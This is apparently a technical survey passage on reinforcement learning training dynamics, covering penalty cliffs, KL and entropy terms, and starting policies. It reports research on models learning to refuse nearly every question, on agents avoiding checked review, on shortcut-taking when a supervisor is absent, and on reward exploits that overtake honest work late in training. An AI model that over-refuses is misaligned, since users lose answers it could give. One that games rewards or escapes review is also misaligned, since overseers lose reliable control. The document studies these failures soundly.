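Che and colleagues proved that resampling does not change the average effect of the reward per sampled response. At that answering rate, each update becomes about 125 times stronger but also needs about 125 times as many samples. The threshold stays at 0.5. A KL penalty acts once per update, so resampling would make it 125 times weaker relative to the reward, but the published version of DAPO has no KL penalty.

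### The same effect at a penalty cliff

Group normalization also matters in the running example, where the agent chooses an amount and pays a fine for going above 50. Suppose σ = 5 and the algorithm compares draws in groups of eight. If one draw exceeds 50, its normalized advantage is about −2.6 whether the fine is 100 or 1,000. Groups with no draw above 50 still push the mean up, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the small reward differences within them.

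| Fine | Best mean | Where the mean settles with group normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.8 | about 43.4 |
| 1,000 | 35.2 | about 43.2 |

The agent crosses on about 9% of draws in both cases. With the larger fine, it earns about −45 on average, when it could have earned about 34. RLOO would leave the best means in the table unchanged, because it does not change the direction of the average gradient.

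These figures are calculations for a very simple agent, and the experiments by Che and colleagues had no penalty cliff of this kind. But the calculations show how an estimator can move an agent closer to a boundary without any change in the reward, and why a larger penalty may not move it back.

### Refusing every question

The second failure does not need group normalization. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v be its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Under the plain policy gradient, the reward pushes v by

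p(1 − p) · [(1 + λ)q − λ]

The sign is right, but the push almost vanishes when p is close to 0.

Suppose training uses four hard questions for every easy one, and the agent's accuracy is 25% on hard questions and 95% on easy ones. At λ = 4.5, an answer loses 3.13 on average on a hard question and earns 0.73 on an easy one, so answering everything loses an average of 2.36 per question. If one shared number controlled the answering rate, training would lower that rate for easy and hard questions alike. The average reward would rise from −2.36 towards 0, so the training curve would look like progress.

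The best policy answers only the easy questions and earns about 0.15 per question. But once the model has stopped answering, p(1 − p) is tiny even for the easy questions, so the reward for answering them hardly affects the policy.

Che and colleagues identify three conditions for this collapse:

- Answering everything loses reward on average.
- The decisions on different questions share parameters and depend on a confidence signal with a limited range. One update then moves many decisions together, and separating them takes a long time.
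- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

Removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the analysed models. With separate parameters for each question, for example, the log-odds settle at their value in the reference policy plus [(1 + λ)q − λ]/β. At β = 0.1, they rise by 7.3 for the easy questions and fall by 31 for the hard ones, so the model answers only the easy ones. The collapse therefore comes from how the network shares what it learns between questions, not from the reward alone.

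The first condition is realistic for difficult questions. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 leaderboard with λ = 1, on which only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it launched. Those scores also reflect the models' own abstentions, so they are only indirect evidence for this condition.

### Why the KL penalty loses its pull

A KL penalty normally holds a policy near the reference policy, and a model that stops answering has moved a long way from it. But the pull of β · KL(current ‖ reference) on the log-odds is

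β · p(1 − p) · (v_ref − v)

The pull from KL(current ‖ reference) contains the same factor, p(1 − p), as the reward's push. As answers become rarer, the distance v_ref − v grows much more slowly than p(1 − p) shrinks, so the pull approaches zero. With KL(reference ‖ current), the pull is β · (p_ref − p), which does not vanish. The table gives both pulls divided by β, for a reference policy that answers 88% of the time.

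| Current answering rate | Pull of KL(current ‖ reference) | Pull of KL(reference ‖ current) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.88 |

An entropy bonus fades in the same way as the first of these. The second would stop a complete collapse but might not leave a useful model. In the mixture above, with one shared answering rate and β = 0.01, the second would balance the reward's push when that rate is about 0.4%.

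Which divergence is penalized also depends on how the software computes the penalty. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) proves that PPO's usual penalty, which is subtracted from the reward, correctly implements KL(current ‖ reference). GRPO instead adds ρ − 1 − ln ρ to the loss for each sample, where ρ is the reference probability divided by the current one. For a choice between answering and abstaining, the average pull of this term is β · (p_ref − p), the kind that does not vanish.

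In practice, though, that average depends on very rare samples. At an answering rate of 0.01%, nearly all of the pull comes from one sample in 10,000, where ρ is about 8,800. An update with 512 samples has only a 5% chance of containing such a sample, and updates without one barely change the model.

### The collapse in language models

Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on short factual questions, using three seeds and 8,000 updates. Accuracy was 15% to 35% on 80% of the questions in the training mixture and at least 90% on the rest. The model's first token had to be a symbol for answering or one for refusing, so the researchers could directly read its probability of answering. They used RLOO as the estimator, with a separate KL term, which rules out group normalization as the cause.

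The researchers also tracked 500 other questions that the model could answer well. In all three seeds, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates, and was at most 0.00002 by the end. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers.

A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept everything else, including those questions' KL term and the random numbers. Its median stayed at 1.000 in every seed, which is good evidence that losses on the hard questions stopped the agent from answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed test batch was zero, compared with 108 in the control run. The gradient of the KL penalty on the answering decision was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the collapsed runs.

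A 7-billion-parameter model behaved differently in the long run. At first it answered only about half of the questions it knew, and its median answering probability fell to around 0.0001. The median stayed there for about 6,000 updates and then recovered, reaching 1.0 by the end, with a mean of 0.65. This run fits the theory's prediction of a long delay rather than a permanent trap, but it had only one seed. Stopping the run after 5,000 updates would have left a model that refused nearly everything.

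The researchers built the training mixture to meet their first condition, and both models belong to the same family. The special first token also makes refusing unusually easy to learn, because a single decision ends the response.

### Results from other groups

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) found a similar collapse without a special first token. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school math problems from GSM8K with either a number or "I don't know" on the last line. Before reinforcement learning, 70.1% of the answers it gave were right, so answering everything breaks even at λ = 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov subtracted the group mean from the reward but did not divide by the standard deviation.

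| Penalty relative to break-even | Seeds | Share of test problems refused after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 times | 1 | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 1 | 6% |
| 4 times | 2 | at least 99% in both |

At four times the break-even penalty, the model refused even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times, answering everything lost reward at first, but the model kept answering, and its accuracy rose above the required 75% within 40 updates. A model can therefore avoid the collapse if its accuracy improves quickly enough. These runs included the kind of KL term common with GRPO, at a weight of only 0.001, which did not prevent the collapse at the highest penalty.

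*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "abstention trap" in which models trained on factual questions using GRPO with λ = 1 rapidly learn to refuse, often until they refuse every question. In the paper's comparison of training methods, a Llama model trained with this reward refused 53.6% of questions in the main test, and a Qwen model refused 83.0%. The paper attributes the trap to groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals, in which refusing always gets the higher advantage. These groups were common early in training, before the models had learned to answer more questions correctly. The paper's remedy is to train mainly for correct answers first and to reward refusals later, only on questions where the whole group fails.

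Other studies report more success. In *TruthRL* (2025), which also used GRPO with λ = 1, refusals rose in one group of questions and fell in another. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Che and colleagues point out that at λ = 1 the designed threshold is already 0.5, so group normalization leaves it unchanged. They also suggest that the training data for *TruthRL* may not have met their first condition, but they did not test this.

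### Confidence reports as a repair

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the designers show only answers with a confidence above 0.82. The threshold still exists, but the model no longer has to learn it.

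The squared term is the Brier score, which is highest on average when c equals the true accuracy q. Its average gradient with respect to c is 2(q − c), which doesn't depend on how often the model answers. If the model reports c = 0.3 on a question it gets right 95% of the time, the gradient is 1.3, regardless of how many other questions are hard.

The reward for correctness, α, removes the incentive to get hard questions wrong on purpose. Without it, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average, but a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence earns 1. With α = 2, the first model earns 1.39 and the second still earns 1. Che and colleagues show that α must be greater than 1 to remove this incentive at every level of accuracy.

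They trained models on the same mixture of questions with α = 2. Coverage is the share of questions with a reported confidence above the threshold.

| Model | Seeds | Coverage at the end | Accuracy at the end | Brier error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3 | 78% to 81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| 7 billion parameters | 1 | 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

The smaller model started with a coverage of 47%, an accuracy of 43% and a Brier error of 0.27, so all three measures improved. A small added component read the confidence from the network's internal state. The experiments did not test confidence that a model states in words, which might be less accurate.

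The estimator still matters after this repair. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that dividing by the group's standard deviation pushes models towards overconfident predictions, while the gradient without the division stays approximately unbiased. *AlphaBet* (2026) tested this by training a forecasting model with and without the division under two scoring rules. The division made the probabilities worse under both rules, mostly by moving them too close to 0 or 1, but hardly changed how often the model's top prediction was right.

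Leaving out the division can hurt training that combines several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, the model's formatting was correct 76% of the time with GRPO and 0% of the time without the division. Designers who want the size of a penalty to count may therefore need another way to balance their rewards.

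### When one option escapes review

A refusal earns a known reward without a check of the answer, so the same mechanism could matter when an agent can choose whether to face review. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar choice by having a 3-billion-parameter coding model judge whether programs were correct. The model earned a reward of 0.3, without a check, for calling a program correct. If it called the program buggy, it earned a reward only if it also supplied an input that made the program fail, which a checker could confirm.

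Before reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 73.5% of these inputs. Each row of the table covers one run and compares the average reward for reporting a real bug, at that success rate, with the guaranteed reward for calling the program correct.

| Reward for reporting a bug, relative to the unchecked claim | Bugs reported after 10 updates | Bugs reported after 100 updates | Correct programs called correct after 100 updates |
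|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 87% | 93% | 45% |

The model reported 66% of bugs before training. In the second row, reporting a real bug earned 25% more reward on average than the unchecked claim, yet the model first stopped reporting bugs and only later began reporting them again. Training on correct programs caused the initial drop because the model learned to say "correct" and began saying it about buggy programs too. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained on buggy programs alone with the same rewards, the model reported 92% of bugs after ten updates. It then overcorrected and called every correct program buggy.

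They also used the gradients to measure this carry-over. In two coding models and two models trained on logic problems, updating on one kind of item moved the verdict on the other kind 0.89 to 1.03 times as far as updating on that other kind directly. This supports the claim that decisions on different questions share parameters closely enough for losses on some to affect the rest.

The parallel with review thresholds is limited because an agent that chooses an amount below a threshold can adjust that amount gradually, and it has no separate action that ends the task at a fixed reward. The collapse applies more directly to an agent that must either act or ask for approval. If most requests in training are too risky to handle alone, the agent might learn to always ask for approval, even for requests it could handle safely.

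Group normalization could also shift this kind of choice. On one of the logic tasks, the checker accepted 77% of the model's attempts, so attempting is worthwhile only if the reward for an accepted attempt is at least 1.3 times the reward for the unchecked claim. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that with normalization, the model would start to favour attempts as soon as the reward for an accepted one exceeded the reward for the claim, but they did not train a model with normalization to check this. In their task the shift would make the model more honest, whereas in the question-answering task normalization encourages answers that are too likely to be wrong. In both cases, normalization favours the risky option when it succeeds often enough, even if the designed reward does not.

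## How does randomness in the policy affect the distance an agent keeps?

The agent in the running example keeps its distance from the line only because its draws vary, and the best distance depends on how much they vary.

### The best margin

Raising the mean μ by a small amount gains that amount on every draw. It also pushes a few more draws over the line, and each of those loses 100. How many more depends on the height of the bell curve at the line. Write z for the margin in standard deviations, (50 − μ)/σ, and φ for the standard bell curve. The slope of the expected reward is then

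dJ/dμ = 1 − 100 · φ(z)/σ

This is zero where φ(z) = σ/100. With σ = 2, φ(z) must be 0.02, and the standard bell curve has that height 2.45 standard deviations from its centre. The best margin is therefore 2 × 2.45 = 4.9, which puts the mean at 45.1.

| Spread σ | Best mean | Chance of crossing 50 | Chance of crossing if the line moves to 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.8 | 2.1% | 5% |
| 2 | 45.1 | 0.7% | 7% |
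| 1 | 47.3 | 0.3% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 48.5 | 0.15% | 85% |

If the reward is unchanged, an agent with less randomness in its policy stays closer to the line. It also crosses less often, because its distance from the line, measured in standard deviations, grows from 2.0 at σ = 5 to 3.0 at σ = 0.5. Judged only by crossings, the agent with σ = 0.5 would look safest of the four.

The last column gives the average reward if the line moves to 48 and nobody retrains the agent. The reward drops from 44.4 to 37.7 with σ = 2, and from 48.4 to about −37 with σ = 0.5.

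Retraining helps only if the line has not moved too far. The bell curve is symmetric, so the point of no return (about 60 at σ = 5) is as far above the line as the best mean is below it. If the line moves down by more than twice that distance, an agent at its old best mean is past the new point of no return, and retraining cannot bring it back. This happens after a move of about 20 at σ = 5, but only 3 at σ = 0.5.

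For a margin to help, the agent's random errors also have to land near the amount it intended. Suppose the agent takes exactly the amount it intends nine times in ten, and otherwise draws at random from the whole range. Its intended amount has no effect on those draws, so it does best to aim for exactly 50.

### SARSA and Q-learning beside a cliff

Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning has a well-known example of an agent that must allow for its own random steps. The agent crosses a grid four rows high and twelve columns wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent usually takes the step it estimates to be best, but with probability ε, here 10%, it takes a random one.

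The shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17, so without random steps the returns would be −13 and −17. Random steps give the agent a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each of the ten edge squares, and the average returns fall to roughly −50 along the edge and −22 along the top.

Two algorithms learn different paths from these same rewards. Both store an estimate Q(s,a) of the return after taking action a on square s. After a step with reward r to a new square s′, each moves its estimate towards a target:

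- SARSA: r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next
- Q-learning: r + the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

Suppose that on a square at the cliff's edge, the best next step is worth −10 and a step off the cliff is worth −110. If the agent steps off 2.5% of the time and otherwise gets −10, SARSA's estimate for the square averages −12.5, while Q-learning's is −10. SARSA's estimates fall all along the edge, so it learns a longer path farther from the cliff. Q-learning learns the path along the edge, and its agent keeps falling off for as long as it explores.

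The expected penalty for walking along the edge shrinks with ε, but a path one row further back always takes two extra steps. At ε = 0.8%, that penalty about equals the two extra steps, since 10 squares × 0.2% × 100 is 2. Below that, the edge is the better path even for SARSA. If exploration falls to zero slowly enough, both algorithms end up on the same 13-step path.

It therefore matters when the designers remove the randomness. If they train with SARSA at ε = 10% and switch exploration off only at deployment, the agent keeps its longer path and never falls. Similarly, if the σ = 2 agent's noise stopped after training, it would always choose 45.1, although without noise even a choice of 48 would stay below the line. If the noise fades during training instead, the agent has time to give up its margin.

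### The gridworld results of 2017

Leike and colleagues tested the difference between the two algorithms in a grid with a flask of whisky on the way to some gold. Drinking the whisky earned 5 points but raised the agent's exploration rate from 20% to 90%, which made it hard to reach the gold, worth 50 points. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, learned to drink the whisky because Q-learning valued it as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold afterwards. When the researchers gave Rainbow SARSA's update rule, it learned to walk around the flask.

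In another grid, an agent came to rely on randomness that a schedule later reduced. Each agent chose between two boxes while an opponent tried to put the reward in the one the agent was less likely to pick. Rainbow learned to push against a wall until a random exploratory step sent it towards one of the boxes. This made its choice unpredictable and worked reasonably well at first, but the strategy became a poor one as the exploration rate fell towards 1%. A2C, which can learn a random policy directly, did almost as well as possible.

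The test closest to the moved line used a bridge across a lake of lava. After a million training steps, the researchers shifted the bridge by one cell. Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. An agent that stood still for all 100 steps would have scored −100. A thin margin could explain why some agents ran straight at the lava, but not why others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The agents had trained on a single layout, so the unfamiliar map may have caused most of the failure. The researchers did not compare different amounts of exploration in this test.

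In a grid with water around an island, the agents trained with both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. The agents could observe their distance from the water, but neither algorithm used that distance as a safety limit.

### What an entropy bonus does to the margin

The calculations so far held σ fixed, but many agents learn their own spread. At the best mean, each extra unit of σ costs z units of reward, so an agent that maximizes reward alone shrinks σ towards zero. (The step allowed by a trust region shrinks with it, which slows the approach.) An entropy bonus of weight α adds α · ln σ to the objective, up to a constant, and so pays α/σ for each extra unit of spread. The two balance when

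α = σz

The right-hand side is the margin, so in the running example the best margin equals the weight of the entropy bonus. A weight of 4.9 gives σ = 2 and a mean of 45.1, and a weight of 1.5 gives σ = 0.5 and a mean of 48.5. A schedule that lowers the weight from 10 to 0 during training moves the best mean from 40 to 50.

This result depends partly on the policy being a bell curve. If the policy could take any shape, the best one would choose each amount with probability proportional to exp(reward/α). At α = 5, its draws would still lie about 5 below the line on average, but the most likely amount would be 50. If the line moved to 48, about 33% of the draws would cross it, compared with about 7% for a bell curve trained with the same bonus. Removing the randomness after training would not help, because the agent would then always take its most likely amount, which is 50.

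### The case for entropy bonuses

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), Eysenbach and Levine argue that training with an entropy bonus also prepares an agent for some changes to its task. A choice between two equally good actions shows why this can work. Suppose an opponent who knows the policy can cut the reward for one action if it raises the reward for the other. The average of exp(cut) over the two actions may not exceed 1, and a raise counts as a negative cut. The worst the opponent can do is as follows.

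| Policy | Entropy | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Half and half | 0.69 | 0 |

The worst loss is always 0.69 minus the entropy, so a policy with more entropy has less to lose.

Moving the penalty line is a much harsher change than this opponent could make, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. When the line moves from 50 to 48, the reward for every amount in between falls by 100. With a bonus of weight 5, the opponent's budget would apply to exp(cut/5), which for a cut of 100 is exp(20), or about 485 million. The agents with a bell curve did better than the guarantee would suggest because the curve's shape forced them to keep most of their draws away from the line.

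### Where the safe actions are few

An entropy bonus can also lead an agent away from a good outcome that requires precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with two decisions. The agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, it then picks a number between −1 and 1, earning 1 if the number lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and losing 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it loses 1 whatever it picks.

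An agent that maximizes reward should go to the good state and aim for the narrow band. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, it instead prefers the bad state, where it is certain to lose. Spreading its choices evenly over the band, which is 0.2 wide, gives an entropy of ln 0.2, or −1.61 (entropy can be negative for continuous choices), so the good state is worth about 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. In the bad state the agent can use the full width of 2, which makes that state worth about −1 + 0.69 = −0.31. The preference reverses if the bonus weight is below about 0.87.

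Zhang and colleagues trained agents on this problem and found the same result. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common algorithm that maximizes reward plus entropy, went to the bad state, and PPO went to the good one. They also proved that states can be added to any task with continuous actions so that the ordinary best policy stays as good as before, but the best policy under the entropy bonus becomes as bad as the worst policy in the original task. More training would not help, because the bad policy is the optimum of the objective with the bonus. The theorem shows only that such tasks exist, so they also ran experiments on simulated vehicles and robots.

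SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. At one point in the vehicle task, the car was about to leave its path, and only a small range of steering and braking would have brought it back. SAC estimated higher values for a broad region of other actions, because the policy could act quite randomly in the states that followed.

SAC did better on the other three tasks, one of which had a penalty much like those in this field. The agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal worth 500, and hitting the wall carried a penalty of 200. Moving closer to the goal also earned reward, which made the area just in front of the wall attractive. PPO's policy settled there and became less random, so it stopped trying the moves that led around the wall. SAC's policy stayed random enough to find the way around. Too little randomness can therefore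 keep an agent on the safe side of a penalty but stop it from finishing its task.

SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so comparing them isn't enough to show that the entropy bonus caused the failures. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of SAC that ignored the bonus wherever it substantially changed the estimated value of actions. This version mostly corrected the vehicle and quadrotor policies, which is better evidence that the bonus was the cause.

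An agent with a narrow safe path between two penalty cliffs would face the same problem as the vehicle. A large entropy bonus could make it give up the path and accept a smaller, certain penalty.

### Small reward changes that flip the best policy

In the running example, stopping at 50 and going to 100 are equally good when inspectors catch exactly half of all crossings. If the catch rate falls to 49.9%, going to 100 becomes the best choice.

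*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses jumps of this kind. A policy cliff, unlike a penalty cliff, is a sudden change in the best policy after a slight change in the reward. Xu proved that when a finite number of actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make any one of them the only best action. To prove this, Xu raised the value of the chosen action slightly and then worked backwards to a reward that produces those values. Splitting the choice evenly between the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump, because with two tied actions the probability of each still changes by one half.

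The value of the best policy changes continuously with the reward, by at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest change in the reward, where γ is the discount factor. A designer who watched only the average reward could therefore miss a complete change in behaviour.

Xu also proved that an entropy bonus makes the best policy change smoothly. If two reward functions differ by at most Δ, the probability that the best policy gives to any set of actions differs between them by at most

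Δ / (2α(1−γ))

In the inspection example with just two options, 50 and 100, a bonus of weight 5 has this effect:

| Catch rate | Best policy without a bonus | Chance of crossing with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | never crosses | 12% |
| 50.1% | never crosses | 49.5% |
| 49.9% | always crosses | 50.5% |
| 40% | always crosses | 88% |

The jump disappears, but the agent now crosses the boundary 12% of the time even when inspectors catch 60% of crossings. Xu acknowledges that stability reduces reward. The theorem guarantees that the policy is stable, but not that it stays within the boundary.

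The bound is also loose for small bonuses. At α = 0.001, a typical weight for language models, and γ = 0.99, it multiplies the reward change by 50,000, so a change of only 0.00002 makes it uninformative. Moving the line changes the reward by 100 for some amounts, so the bound is no use there.

The theorems describe the best policy for each reward, but training may not reach it. Xu notes that sampling noise could keep moving a policy between nearly tied strategies, but leaves this out of the analysis.

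To test sensitivity in practice, Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general tasks. A slight change to the safety reward model led to large shifts in scores on safety and values benchmarks. So did removing about 200 training prompts that people had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. These results fit the theory, but Xu compared only one trained model per condition, and two runs with the same reward can also differ.

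### Entropy collapse in language models

Language models often lose most of their randomness during reinforcement learning, which researchers call entropy collapse. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics with GRPO. They traced it mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which training makes more likely. If the model already favours these tokens, the alternatives become rarer still.

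The clip on each update affects how quickly the policy loses randomness. With the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the clip stops the increase, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 1.28, unlikely tokens had more room to grow, and entropy rose during training instead of collapsing. A setting meant to keep updates small therefore changed how random the final policy was. Looser limits don't always preserve randomness, though, since removing the clip altogether still led to some collapse.

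Collapse also made the models overconfident. After training, they gave higher probabilities to both their correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between the two narrowed. A small entropy bonus reduced this effect, and a negative bonus, which speeds up the collapse, made it worse. This could matter for oversight if a person reviews only low-confidence answers, because a confidence threshold would separate correct answers from incorrect ones less well.

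A language model's randomness also differs from the noise in the running example. If an agent writes a $480 refund one digit at a time, a random first digit can turn it into $980. Requesting $430 instead would not make a wrong first digit less likely. Randomness in single tokens may therefore give the agent little reason to keep a margin below a $500 limit.

### Why bonuses can fail over long outputs

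An entropy bonus looks like the natural remedy for collapse, but it often fails in language models. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, blame the size of the vocabulary and the length of the output. A model may have 150,000 tokens to choose from, and at most points nearly all of them would be nonsense. If a bonus raises the probability of each by one in 150 million, the model picks a nonsense token 0.1% of the time. Let ε be that share and T the number of tokens in the output. The chance of an output without any such token is (1 − ε)^T:

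| Length T | Chance of no nonsense token at ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 32 | 97% |
| 512 | 60% |
| 4,096 | 1.7% |
| 8,192 | 0.03% |

The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a bad token, which is sometimes too pessimistic, but the experiments followed the same pattern. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, using several bonus weights and output length limits. On competition mathematics problems, small bonuses helped with a 512-token limit, but every weight they tried reduced accuracy at limits of 4,096 tokens and above. In a number puzzle with a 512-token limit, the largest weight, 0.01, reduced accuracy from 64.12% to nearly zero.

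*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from theory. Shen's bound on the reward a model can lose to an entropy bonus grows with output length and the logarithm of vocabulary size. In a test problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when 5 or fewer were.

The useful range of weights for the entropy term can be narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a weight of 0.001 caused no trouble, but at 0.005 the model's entropy had exploded by step 40. The model then chose its first token almost uniformly from the whole vocabulary, and its answers were mostly meaningless.

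Several remedies apply the entropy bonus only to plausible tokens. Huang and colleagues, for example, calculate entropy over the two most likely tokens, or over the smallest set of tokens that covers 99% of the probability. They report better results than with PPO alone or with an ordinary bonus. Other remedies adjust the bonus's weight during training. Shen found that a fixed weight could keep entropy steady for 200 steps and then fail to, and proposed raising the weight when entropy is too low and lowering it when entropy is too high. Jin and colleagues used a similar rule to hold entropy near its starting level, and their model was more accurate on a mathematics competition than one trained without a bonus.

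### Randomness and exploits

These language-model studies judge an entropy bonus mainly by how well models solve their tasks, so they give little evidence about exploits. Çağatan and Zhao provide more direct evidence from the absent-supervisor grid, where a small entropy bonus did not stop the shortcut-taking, but they varied only the size of the bonus and not its schedule. Leike and colleagues lowered the entropy weight during A2C's training on that grid but did not compare this with a constant weight.

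A simple calculation suggests that no schedule for the entropy bonus would have removed the exploit. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns 6 more than the long route. If the agent makes a single choice between the two routes, then under an entropy bonus of weight α the best policy takes the shortcut with odds of exp(6/α) to 1. It takes the shortcut 99.8% of the time at α = 1 and 73% of the time at α = 6. Even a very large bonus would only bring the share down to about one half, and lowering the weight during training would raise the share again.

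## How much depends on the policy that training starts from?

Two runs use the same reward, the same optimizer and σ = 2, but start from different means. The agent that starts at 30 climbs to its best mean, 45.1, and stays there. The agent that starts at 60 climbs to the top of the range, where it gets no reward.

### Starting on the wrong side of a cliff

As with the earlier start at 80, the penalty does not push an agent at 60 back toward 50. Only about one draw in 3.5 million falls below 50 and avoids the penalty, so the slope of the expected reward is almost exactly 1, the same as at 30.

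The cliff pushes the mean down only between the best mean and the point of no return. That range depends on the spread.

| Spread σ | Means that the cliff pushes down |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33.4 to 66.6 |
| 5 | 39.8 to 60.2 |
| 2 | 45.1 to 54.9 |
| 0.5 | 48.5 to 51.5 |

The less random the starting policy is, the more it matters which side of the oversight boundary it starts on. Extra randomness early in training can move an agent from the unsafe side to the safe side. At σ = 10, an agent whose mean starts at 60 moves down to 33.4. If σ then shrinks slowly to 2, the mean rises to 45.1 but stays on the safe side.

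Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the reward hardly varies across the model's answers to it. For example, if every amount above 50 earned the same −50, an agent at 60 would stay there instead of climbing.

### Warm starts in control tasks

An untrained robot often starts out safe because it can't do much. The four-legged robot that Achiam and colleagues trained with a Lagrangian method stayed roughly within its cost limit until it learned to run. A robot already trained to imitate a good runner would skip that period, and its costs could be high from the first update.

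Lagrangian methods also need a starting value for the multiplier λ. In the earlier numerical example, engineers who carried over λ = 4 from a previous run would keep the cost at its limit of 25 throughout, instead of letting it peak at 37.8.

An agent trained by imitation also inherits the demonstrator's position relative to the limit. Suppose a person usually chose amounts around 60 before the limit of 50 existed. With σ = 2, an agent that imitates them starts beyond the point of no return, and a KL penalty towards the imitated policy would also keep it above the limit. Ray and colleagues compared algorithms in Safety Gym, not starting policies, so their results don't show how large such effects are in practice.

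### A model with three actions

Many exploits are just rare at the start of training, with no line that the agent could start on the wrong side of. In July 2026 Geodesic, a research group that studies starting points for reinforcement learning, published a toy model of this case. The agent chooses between failing (reward 0), honest work (0.8) and an exploit (1). Honest work averages 0.8 because the agent can solve only 80% of the tasks, while the exploit always works.

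Each action i has an adjustable score, and its probability pᵢ is proportional to the exponential of that score (a softmax). The policy gradient changes the score by

pᵢ · (rᵢ − R̄)

where rᵢ is the action's reward and R̄ is the current average reward. The update is therefore probability times advantage, so a common action with a modest advantage can grow faster than a rare one with a large advantage.

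| | Failing | Honest work | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Update | −0.131 | +0.114 | +0.017 |
| Probability later on | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Update | −0.008 | +0.0039 | +0.0041 |

At the start, the honest action's update is about seven times larger than the exploit's. Once honest work is common, the average reward is close to 0.8, so honest work has almost no advantage and the exploit's update is slightly larger.

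With exact gradients and a step size of 1, honest work passes 90% within 20 updates and stays above it until about update 800. The exploit remains below 3% for the first 700 updates, so an agent whose training stopped at update 500 would have looked safe. The exploit then overtakes honest work around update 840 and exceeds 90% before update 880.

A warm start can make this delay much longer. If the exploit starts at 0.2% instead of 2%, it needs over 120,000 updates to overtake honest work. But Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that in this kind of model the options with the highest reward, here the exploit, always take over if training follows the exact gradient for long enough.

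The length of the delay also depends on the optimizer. A natural gradient measures steps by how much they change the action probabilities, and TRPO moves in approximately this direction. Barzdukas and colleagues note that using a natural gradient turns the model into the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. The log-odds of the exploit against honest work then rise at a constant rate of 0.2, the difference in reward. The exploit takes 11 units of training time to become as likely as honest work if it starts at 2%, and 23 if it starts at 0.2%. Making the exploit ten times rarer therefore doubles the delay under a natural gradient, but multiplies it by about 150 under the ordinary gradient.

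### Behaviours that earn the same reward

When two behaviours earn the same reward, the start decides which one wins. Suppose an agent fails 80% of the time, uses method A 15% of the time and method B 5% of the time, and both methods earn 1. The advantages are equal, but A is more common and so gets larger updates, which make it more common still. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. With exact gradients, the probabilities pass through these values:

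| Failing | Method A | Method B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 3 |
| 43% | 48% | 9% | 5 |
| 7% | 87% | 6% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.7% | 134 |

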